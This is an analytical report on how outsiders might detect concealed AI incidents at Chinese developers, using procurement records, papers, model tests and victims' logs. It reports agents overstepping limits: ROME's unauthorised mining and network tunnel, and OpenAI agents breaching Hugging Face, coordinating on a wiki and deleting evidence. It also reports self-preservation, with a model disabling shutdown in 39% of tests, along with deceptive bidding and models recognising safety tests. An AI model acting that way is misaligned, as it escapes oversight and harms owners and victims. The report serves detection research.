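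Server orders look like the least useful sign of a hidden AI incident. An agent that copies itself onto a machine doesn't break it, so engineers would normally wipe the disks and reinstall the software rather than buy a new machine. Even if they did replace a few hundred servers, large Chinese AI companies buy so much hardware that the order would not stand out. A sudden rental of 10,000 extra chips would also be weak evidence, since the developer is much more likely to be training or launching a model than hiding an accident.

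Emergency security contracts would be more directly tied to an incident. An analyst could search for 应急响应 (incident response) together with 智能体 (AI agent), or look for purchases marked 单一来源 (single source), meaning that the buyer skipped competitive bidding, as Chinese rules allow in an emergency. But public procurement rules bind government offices, public hospitals and other bodies that spend public money, so the notices would mostly come from them and not from AI developers. A private developer such as DeepSeek can hire a security firm without publishing anything. If the agent never left the developer's own servers, there would probably be no notice.

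Other events can also lead many buyers to turn to the same suppliers at once. After Wang Lihong's warning and TC260's new framework in September 2026, cautious officials across China had good reason to buy protection against AI agents. A surge in such contracts that autumn would be about as likely without a hidden incident as with one.

Cancelled contracts may be the most promising sign to look for, because many customers are public bodies with no stake in the developer's reputation. Suppose 300 public hospitals use the same diagnostic agent, and 1% of them normally end the contract early in any month. Three cancellations in a month would be normal, but 40, spread over several provinces, would be hard to explain by chance. The cause could still be a price rise or a rumour, but the analyst would have 40 named hospitals to call and a product to test. Tracking cancellations would also catch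 failures that reach many users, which are the most likely to hurt people.

Death statistics would reveal an AI incident only if it were a catastrophe. About 28,500 people die in China on an ordinary day. If a failure in medical software killed 500 people across the country over a month, it would raise that month's deaths by less than 0.1%, far less than a mild influenza season does. In a city of a million people, where about 140 deaths a week would be normal, 500 in one week would be obvious, but only to someone with the city's death register. Outsiders would have to rely on sources such as university obituaries, which would reveal the increase only if enough professors were among the dead.

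To avoid the mistakes made over Wuhan, an analyst using any of these records to discover incidents would need to choose the search terms, the comparison regions and the size of a suspicious jump before looking at the data, and count false alarms as well as hits. The analyst would also need a baseline. For cancelled AI contracts, a year of monthly figures from months without a known incident would help show whether 40 cancellations is unusually high.

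### Can outsiders still read the notices?

Foreign researchers could read large numbers of Chinese tenders in 2018 and 2021, but it is less clear how many they can read from abroad at the end of 2026. In 2023 Chinese data providers restricted foreign access to several academic and business databases, and some government websites do not load for visitors outside China. Purchases that involve state secrets are not made public. Officials have also seen how Zenz and AFP used routine notices, and a department that expects foreign readers can describe a purchase vaguely or not publish it.

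Commercial sites make it harder to remove tender notices completely. They copy notices from thousands of public bodies and sell the information to suppliers, so a copy can survive after an official deletes the original. Several entries in Zenz's list and all the contracts in the PCR report came from such sites. Beijing has a reason to keep the system open within China, because Chinese companies need to find out what the government wants to buy. A researcher with a contact or a rented server in China may be able to use that access. But commercial sites can also block foreign visitors, and their operators have no reason to keep old notices that no supplier will pay to read. Anyone who wants this evidence will therefore have to start copying it before an incident occurs.

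## Published papers and released models

Once researchers post a paper to a foreign archive, their employer cannot take every copy back. Chinese AI developers publish many papers and release many of their models, so outsiders have a lot to read and test. In one case, a paper on another subject described an AI agent breaking its limits, and the press took more than two months to notice.

### ROME

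A team affiliated with Alibaba trained ROME, an AI agent for long programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which is 36 pages long, is mostly about the software the team built to train ROME. The abstract doesn't mention an accident, but a section on safety data describes one.

The team called an urgent meeting after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from its training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside hacker, but the alerts recurred over several training runs with no clear pattern. The team then compared the alert times with its records of the agent's activity and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes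 in which the agent was using tools and running code. The researchers concluded that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted some of its training chips to mining. The task prompts contained no instructions to do either.

Alibaba Cloud's alarms therefore went off well before anyone understood the cause. The researchers blamed a hacker at first and needed the agent's logs to correct the mistake. A foreign intelligence agency that had intercepted only the alerts would probably have blamed a hacker too.

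The team published all this in English but did not draw attention to it. The account does not include the date of the incident, the number of episodes, the amount of computing power the agent diverted, the owner of the computer it contacted, or any mention of a report to a regulator. The direct loss was probably far below 5 million yuan, the threshold at which Chinese firms must report a loss, so the authorities too may have learned of the incident from the paper, if they noticed it at all.

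### Sixty-six days unnoticed

The paper appeared on 31 December 2025 on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post work before peer review. The first version contained the whole account. The team posted a revised version on 4 January 2026, but arXiv keeps earlier versions available, so an edit could not have hidden the passage.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* covered the incident on 7 March, 66 days after the paper's first version. The incident drew wide attention only after Alexander Long, head of the AI company Pluralis, pointed out the passage on X that week, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Long described it as "buried in an Alibaba tech report". Neither Alibaba nor the researchers immediately answered reporters' questions.

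The full detection lag was longer than 66 days, because the incident happened before the team wrote it up. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models that ROME builds on in April 2025, so the incident probably happened between then and December. The lag from the incident to the first press coverage would then be about two to ten months.

The paper was public during those 66 days. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, one participant suggested that readers were skipping such safety sections because most are boilerplate. Another wondered why the researchers had not publicized the incident themselves.

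Incident databases did not catch the ROME incident sooner. *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also dates from 7 March and relies on press articles. Its AI-generated explanation of why the case counts as an incident discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit and AI-powered toys, which are unrelated to ROME.

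A simple search could have shortened the delay to a day or two. Suppose Chinese laboratories post 1,000 AI papers a week, and one of them describes a real incident. A language model reads them all and flags 90% of papers that describe an incident and 2% of those that don't. It would wrongly flag about 20 papers and would probably flag the right one too. A person could read those 21 passages in about an hour. False alarms are much easier to check here than in a search of satellite images, where each one may require buying another picture.

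The search would work only as long as researchers keep publishing such passages. A few paragraphs in the ROME team's technical paper became international news about a rogue AI, and the next team may leave such passages out.

### What the paper leaves open

Most of the press coverage repeats the paper, so it doesn't confirm the incident. Some articles also add their own explanations for the agent's behavior. The Block suggested the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explained the mining as a way to get a high score in training. Wang and colleagues call the actions "instrumental side effects" of training but do not show what the agent was trying to achieve.

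The agent may not even have been ROME. The researchers refer to training runs, but a LessWrong participant noticed that the account appears in the part of the paper on data preparation. At that stage, other models solve tasks, and ROME later learns from their solutions. *Let It Flow* (2025) names a Qwen model and Anthropic's Claude as examples of these teachers. The table includes this possibility and others raised in the discussion.

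| Explanation | Reason to consider it | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| ROME acted unprompted during training | The alerts coincided with the agent's use of tools | The complete logs |
| A teacher model did it | The account is in the section on data | The model's name in the logs, or Anthropic's records if it was Claude |
| A model went off script during a security exercise | A follow-up post that participants attributed to Alibaba | The task prompt |
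| A hacker planted instructions that the agent followed | Hackers often mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines | The files and web pages the agent had read |
| An employee used the agent to mine | Mining earns money | The account that received the money |

According to the follow-up post, the model had to investigate unusual processor use on a server and chose to simulate a cryptocurrency miner as part of the exercise. If so, the mining was a badly judged simulation, but that does not obviously explain the connection to an outside computer or why the researchers complained of higher operating costs.

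Another participant reported that an AI-text detector had marked the incident passage as machine-written and most of the paper as human-written. That is weak evidence that the incident was invented, since Chinese researchers writing in English might use a model just to polish a paragraph. A team that invented the story to attract attention would also probably not have left it in the middle of a paper and said nothing more.

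The alarms and the agent's role in setting them off are probably real. It is much less certain why the agent behaved as it did and which model it used. Outsiders cannot settle either question without the logs, even though this developer described the incident voluntarily.

### The Reuters review

Six months after the ROME story broke, Baptista and Chen published the broadest search so far for similar cases. They searched more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, replicated themselves or tested their boundaries. Most were controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures. The reporters found no evidence that an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

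In the simulated business tender, researchers told each agent what its product could do and what the customer required, then asked it to bid. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. After the agents had learned from earlier rounds, deception rose by another 12 to 20 percentage points. In a different study, 11 agents running on Chinese and American models faced broken tools and missing files, and some guessed or fabricated results. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, they had enough information to detect that they had failed, so these were not ordinary factual errors.

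Experts read the results somewhat differently. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape were present. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thought the Chinese examples were not particularly dangerous at current capability levels, but expected misbehaviour to become harder to handle as agents improve. These views are compatible, and neither is about whether an escape has already happened.

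ROME complicates the finding that no agent escaped. According to Newtalk's account of the review, security systems detected and blocked ROME's activity, but Wang and colleagues write that the agent "established and used" the outside connection. They don't describe the model copying itself to another machine, so it is reasonable to say that ROME broke its limits without escaping. Newtalk also dates the event to March 2026, when the press noticed it, although the paper had been public since December.

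Scott Singer's warning that incidents in China might not be publicly reported applies to this search too. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a developer would describe a real escape in a published document one time in ten, and that reporters would find the passage four times in five. The search would then find nothing 92% of the time if an escape had happened and 100% of the time if it had not. An empty search therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 and lowers the odds of an escape by only 8%.

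ROME shows that a Chinese team will sometimes describe an embarrassing failure, but this one was useful for the team's research. The team analysed the logs, sorted the problems it found into three categories and built new training data from them. A company would get no such benefit from publishing an incident that had damaged a customer's systems.

### Few safety results to read

A developer could also mention an incident in the safety results it publishes with a new model, but Chinese developers rarely publish any. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

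| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

For the remaining 13 releases, the developers presumably disclosed something about safety but gave no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. The companies may have tested many more models privately. The total also goes back to 2021, when few people expected a safety report with every model, so the share for recent flagship models could be higher.

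Because nearly every release comes without a safety report, a missing one is almost no evidence of a hidden problem. Even if developers with something to hide never published a report, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1 ÷ 0.949, or 1.05. A missing report would be stronger evidence at a company that normally publishes results, but with 31 results spread over 857 releases, few Chinese developers can have published that regularly.

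The 22 results published after launch could still help outsiders find a flaw a developer already knew about. But by then, people would have been using the model without that information.

### Testing what the developer releases

Outsiders can also run their own tests. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in 34 evaluations of how it behaves as an agent. The group used DeepSeek's public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from the company, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Testing began on 4 October, 13 days before the model's release, so the earliest runs were presumably on older DeepSeek models that Fangcun used for comparison.

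The new model did better than its predecessors in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, and in 2% when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere.

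The drop from 39% to 2% makes it hard to infer what happened at DeepSeek in the past. An engineer who always includes an instruction to allow shutdown might hardly ever see the problem, while one who leaves it out could see it several times a day. Outsiders don't know which instructions DeepSeek's engineers used.

Such results still matter to the model's users. In the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many AI models. Fangcun's warning became public 11 days after the release, much sooner than most evidence about accidents in earlier cases.

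Fangcun's method would work on any model with a public interface, but outsiders can do more with an open-weight model. Once they have a copy, the developer cannot alter it, and they can repeat a test as often as their computers allow. They can also compare the model with the one the developer built it from.

Repetition matters because dangerous behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each attempt, then

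attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Catching a model that broke out of its limits once in 10,000 tasks would therefore take about 30,000 test runs. Few outside groups would run one scenario that many times. A developer might see the behaviour much sooner, because training involves many attempts. Wang and colleagues trained ROME on more than a million records of agents carrying out tasks, and a one-in-10,000 failure would turn up about 100 times in a million attempts. An outside group could run 1,000 tests and miss a problem the developer's engineers already knew about.

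### Models that recognise a test

Fangcun cautioned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to know that it was in a test. In June 2026, Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, published results for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) on an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, the Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

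*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can recognize a safety test. The written reasoning from DeepSeek's model included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. A model could presumably suspect a test without writing that down, and testers would then have more trouble noticing.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is:

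measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 30% of the rest. Testers would measure a rate of 6.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%), while the rate in real use could be close to 30%. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may act as the villain if the plot seems to call for one. Fangcun's 39% could therefore be too low or too high.

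Developers face the same problem. Clement Neo, who founded Neo Research, warned that developers' own tests might not reflect how a model behaves once people are using it. A company could then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. If outsiders later found the flaw, that would not show that the company had known about it.

### Looking for a past incident in a model

Testing a released model might be a poor way to find an incident that the developer has already dealt with. After the firewall alerts, the ROME team wrote tasks with hidden security hazards, added examples of an agent handling them safely, and used this material in later training. If the training worked, the released model should be less likely to repeat the behaviour, and a tester could find nothing wrong because the problem had been fixed.

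Outsiders might be able to detect the repair. The Block describes ROME as an open-source model built on Alibaba's Qwen3, so a tester could give both models the same tasks and measure how often each probes a network without permission. If ROME were only slightly safer in general but far safer on network tasks, that would suggest its developers had trained against this behaviour in particular. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison to look for incidents. This method would also produce false alarms, because a developer may train against a danger after reading about someone else's accident. After March 2026, any AI company had reason to add training examples about unauthorised mining.

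None of this works for a model that the developer never releases. Companies test their newest systems internally before launch and abandon some of them. A released model may also differ from the version involved in the incident, because further training changes its parameters. A team that discovers an agent misbehaving halfway through training may have a saved copy from that day, but the copy stays on the company's servers. If the team deletes it to free up space, nobody can test that version again.

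## Logs held by foreign companies and victims

A Chinese AI company can delete its own records of its traffic, but it can't delete the copy that an American company keeps. In 2026, such copies revealed that two leading Chinese developers had apparently been sending their customers' requests abroad without telling the customers.

### Customer requests that ended up at Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* on 10 September 2026. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of illicit distillation on a huge scale, meaning that they secretly trained their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards.

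Moonshot and DeepSeek went further. When a customer sent a question to Moonshot's Kimi model, Moonshot sometimes forwarded it to Claude and showed the customer Claude's reply as if Kimi had written it. Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges to train its own models. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, about what an ordinary user might send, which is presumably why Moonshot used so many.

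When people used DeepSeek's models through coding tools such as Claude Code, DeepSeek similarly forwarded selected users' requests to Claude. Its software first looked for text that identified the tool. Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, but this figure covers the whole distillation campaign, and Anthropic does not say how many began with a customer. Moonshot's campaign came to more than 23 million exchanges between May and July.

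The customers had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving what they typed. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies. Through DeepSeek, Anthropic received a Chinese technology company's plans for its flagship AI programme, credentials for a Russian government database, and requests from engineers building a police system that would compare people's movements with police records.

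Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, writes that all seven companies relayed customer requests to Claude. Anthropic's claims are narrower. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved customers' conversations and fed them to Claude later, but it found no sign that Xiaomi used Claude to answer customers. It does not accuse Alibaba of relaying customer requests, although Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, at more than 151 million exchanges.

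Secret forwarding also makes outside tests of Chinese models less reliable. A researcher who tested Kimi through Moonshot's interface during those ten days may have been testing Claude some of the time. There is no sign that this happened in Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek in October, but an outsider can rule out forwarding only by running a downloaded copy of the model.

### How a provider links accounts to a company

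Anthropic describes its method only in outline, presumably because more detail would help the companies evade detection. It looks for irregular patterns in account records, groups the accounts that seem to belong to one proxy service, and then tries to identify the organisation using them.

Accounts that look unrelated may share a payment card or a network address, or send requests with identical wording. Alibaba's software, for example, added the same instruction to every request. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool, which was another clue that one customer was behind both.

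An unusual shared feature is much better evidence of who sent a request than a common one. Suppose a sentence appears in 90% of one company's requests and in one in 10,000 of everyone else's. Finding it in a request gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,000, in favor of that company. A network address in Singapore that thousands of people use would have a ratio much closer to 1.

Naming the company is harder, because one proxy service can have many customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider therefore needs clues in the requests, such as an internal project name or an employee's login. The timing of requests can also help.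 Most of Xiaomi's requests began just as the free trial of its own model was ending.

A provider could also test a suspected relay directly by sending Kimi a random string of 20 letters through Moonshot's interface and then searching its own logs for that string. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so a match by chance is practically impossible. A match would show that Moonshot, or a supplier it used, had passed the request on.

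### Anthropic's interests and Beijing's response

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. A report that they copy Claude and expose their customers' secrets could win Anthropic business and strengthen the case in Washington for restricting its Chinese rivals. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in naming these companies, but nobody else can check the claim without its logs.

Still, Anthropic's basic account is probably right. Some of the details are unfavourable to the company, which admits that some attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning succeeded and says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding. Inventing such specific figures would also be risky, because Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, who could ask to see the records. Outsiders have less reason to trust every judgement about who a particular user was.

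The US security agencies' advisory on distillation, published two days before Anthropic's report, also accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, along with three other Chinese companies. The agencies may have relied on records from Anthropic and other American developers, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation of Anthropic's report. Beijing rejected the advisory's claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Reuters reported in November that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. That defence concerns whether distillation is acceptable, so it does not contradict the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on their customers' data.

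China's internet regulator seems to have taken that claim seriously. On 22 September the technology publication The Information reported that the regulator had summoned all seven companies and was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. According to Stan, who had not independently verified the report, officials had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

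The regulator is not focusing on Alibaba's much larger campaign, which suggests that it cares more about Chinese data reaching an American company than about the copying of American models. The investigation is only weak evidence that Anthropic is right, because a regulator could hardly ignore a published claim that footage from outside army sites had gone to the United States, whether or not it was true. The findings would be much better evidence, because officials can demand the companies' own logs, but they do not have to publish what they find.

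The regulator also appears to have learned of the problem from an American company. If DeepSeek or Moonshot had already reported the transfers, Anthropic's report would presumably not have prompted an investigation.

None of this involved an AI model getting out of control, but the same kind of log could record such an incident by accident. Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments for its models. If an engineer at either company pasted a puzzling security alert into Claude and asked what had caused it, Anthropic would have a copy of the alert and perhaps of the engineer's explanation. Someone would still have to find that exchange among the roughly 190 million that Anthropic attributes to Chinese developers. Anthropic will also receive fewer such exchanges as it gets better at banning these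 developers' accounts.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

A company that is attacked has its own logs. The best-documented attack by escaped AI agents was on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both described it publicly, so it shows what can be learned from logs under good conditions. The dates below come from the two companies.

| Date in July | What happened |
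|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it and says it does not know which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19 | An alert flags odd activity inside OpenAI's systems, but nobody there connects it with Hugging Face |
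| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and the two companies compare their evidence |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The victim, Hugging Face, therefore noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that several alerts together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days people would normally have needed. Commercial American models had refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines.

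Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible because the attack involved thousands of separate actions across many short-lived computing environments. It could not tell whose agents they were, and it did not know whether they ran on a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or on an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI did not know either. The alert on 19 July came from other activity, inside OpenAI's own network, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company saw the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about the credentials. OpenAI's technical report describes three matches between the two companies' investigations. The first was that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. This did not prove a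 connection, because the agents had collected many credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and another intruder could have found the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, and an account on a third company's service that appeared in OpenAI's investigation too. It would be very hard to explain all three matches by coincidence.

The victim's own records therefore contained a server name that pointed to OpenAI. Hugging Face has not said whether it had recognised the name before OpenAI called. Attribution took nine days from the start of the intrusion and depended on OpenAI searching its own files and calling Hugging Face.

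On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the same type of test and advised that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several missed warnings. A developer can hold all the evidence of an incident and still not know that it has caused one. If a foreign victim asked a Chinese company in that position whether its agents were responsible, the company could say no in good faith.

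### What outsiders found afterwards

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, but outside researchers kept finding activity that the report did not fully describe. The independent German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts in May and mapped parts of the platform's network. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, made the discovery public on 16 September, about four months after the activity began on 13 May.

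OpenAI acknowledged the use of someone else's credential to look for a biology file during that period, and its technical report also describes agents using six exposed credentials on 26 May to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged only the search for the biology file. Researchers who reviewed the new evidence understood the activity as probing for weaknesses, but OpenAI did not describe it that way. OpenAI confirmed that it had notified Hugging Face privately after reviewing Wiedermann-Möller's findings. Nobody has found direct evidence that the activity in May led to the July attack.

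Hugging Face presumably had some record of the May activity, but OpenAI still had to tell it what the researcher had found. Other victims also had traces they did not understand. Agents began posting on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for programmers, on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and removed the posts as spam, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. The agents then made about 13,000 more edits in a week. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Despite this surge, nobody realised what the posts were until late August, The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports.

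The moderator detected the agents in June, and it took about three more months to attribute their edits to OpenAI. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other customers, so the addresses alone were weak evidence. The agents also identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). A prankster could have made the same claim, but OpenAI later acknowledged the activity on the wiki.

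Wiedermann-Möller gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search the internet for the same odd names and phrases. He and other volunteers then found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of these sites had only a few posts, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

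The largest find came from a startup called Parse. Its founders learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found web links in which agents had hidden pieces of code. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that they decoded more than 80,000 scripts from the July attack. Hugging Face recognised the scripts from its own investigation but had not known about this list of links. The agents had tried to delete evidence of their work, but the links were still public more than two months later because they were on a service the agents did not control.

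Records on someone else's computer can still be lost. An intruder with enough access can erase the victim's logs, and many organisations delete old logs to save space. If a victim kept its logs for 90 days, entries from 13 May would have disappeared on 11 August, before the press reported the activity. Evidence lasts longer when the agent passed through several companies' systems, since each company may keep records for a different length of time.

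### DeepSeek's open database

Outsiders can sometimes reach a developer's own logs. On 29 January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet without a password. Wiz had decided to check DeepSeek's security after the R1 model made the company famous. The researchers listed DeepSeek's public web addresses, checked them for unusual open ports, and found the database within minutes.

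DeepSeek's exposed database contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. Anyone who found the database could have run commands on it. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch.

If an agent had misbehaved on the systems that fed this database, a stranger might have been able to read about it in the developer's own records. Nobody has reported finding such a record, but that is almost no evidence that none existed, because Wiz limited its search for ethical reasons. DeepSeek may not have known about the exposure until Wiz contacted it, so it may not have been concealing anything.

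The database Wiz found was also easier to attribute than the Hugging Face intrusion, because it was at one of DeepSeek's own web addresses. But a company usually corrects such a mistake within hours of finding out, so outsiders cannot count on learning about an AI incident this way.

### A Chinese agent attacking through rented machines

Suppose a Chinese developer is testing an agent that runs on the company's own model. The agent escapes the test environment, rents or takes over machines in Singapore, and uses them to break into a hospital's server in Germany. The developer finds out a week later and says nothing. Several organisations would each have part of the evidence.

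| Who has records | What they could show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The intruder's commands, their times and the address of the machine in Singapore | Who controlled that machine |
| The company renting out the machine | The customer's account, payments and connections | Whether the customer was the attacker, a front or another victim |
| A reseller or proxy service | Who paid for access | Possibly everything, if it keeps no records |
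| The provider of the AI model | Every instruction and answer, if the agent used a model on a foreign company's servers | Everything, if the developer ran its own model |
| The developer | Almost the whole story | Little, but outsiders cannot see it |

The hospital would have a fair chance of noticing a break-in but more trouble finding out who was responsible. Part of the attack on Hugging Face passed through an environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Modal told Axios that the agent had exploited a weakness in the customer's code (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). An investigator who traced the attack only as far as the rental account would therefore have blamed the customer, who was also a victim.

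The chance of getting through every step falls quickly. As a rough guess, say the hospital has a 60% chance of noticing the intrusion. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the company in Singapore still has the records and hands them over, and then a 30% chance that they lead to the real operator. The chance of completing all three steps is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9%

If the agent had rented the machines from a Chinese cloud company, the second figure would probably be lower.

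The model provider's records would be the most useful, as another case in Anthropic's report shows. Anthropic traced attacks on roughly 50 organisations to two people it described as undergraduates in Hunan, who had used Claude to run swarms of agents. They retrieved citizens' records from one target, a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic could see the attacks because its own model was doing much of the work. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no record of the attacks. A Chinese developer testing its own model would leave no such record abroad either.

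The hospital might not suspect an accident, because criminals and spies also use AI agents. Its log could look the same whether someone had ordered the attack or an agent had escaped from a test. The best clue may be what the agent was looking for. OpenAI's agents searched Hugging Face's internal messages for information about the test they were taking, which a thief would have little reason to look for.

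Suppose that one in 1,000 attacks by AI agents is an escape and the rest are deliberate. Suppose also that half of escaped agents search for test answers, compared with one in 1,000 agents sent deliberately. Such a search would then be 500 times as likely from an escaped agent (0.5 ÷ 0.001), so finding one would raise the odds of an escape from 1:999 to about 1:2. The hospital's investigators should then take the possibility of an escape seriously, though a deliberate attack would still be more likely. An escaped agent looking for something ordinary, such as computing power, would leave no comparable clue.

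Even a search for test answers would not identify the developer. Notes in Chinese would be weak evidence, since many models write Chinese and a hacker can ask for any language. The name of a Chinese company's internal server would be better evidence, as OpenAI's server name was, though an attacker could plant it to frame the company. In July OpenAI supplied the matching records itself. The Chinese developer could refuse to do so and say that someone else had downloaded its model, and the hospital's logs might not be enough to disprove this.

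## Which methods would reveal which AI incident

The methods worth trying depend on where the agent went and whom it harmed. The German hospital's logs, for example, would not help if the agent had never left its developer's servers.

### Four imagined incidents

Suppose a Chinese developer knows about each of the following incidents and says nothing. In a *contained escape*, an agent in training finds a password, copies itself to other machines in the developer's cluster and runs there for three days. In a *domestic spread*, an agent breaks into the systems of four other Chinese companies through a cloud service they share, and deletes files at two of them. In a *foreign attack*, an agent breaks into the hospital's server in Germany. In a *product fault*, an update makes a popular agent occasionally delete customers' files, and the developer fixes it a month later.

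The table rates how likely each method is to lead somebody outside China to notice that something was wrong. *Likely* means a better than even chance, *possible* means between one in ten and even, and *unlikely* means less than one in ten. The ratings are judgements based on how the methods have performed on other kinds of incident.

| Method | Contained escape | Domestic spread | Foreign attack | Product fault | Probable lag if it works |
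|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Days to months |
| Seismic sensors | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No signal to detect |
| Government intelligence | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Days for the agency, perhaps years for the public |
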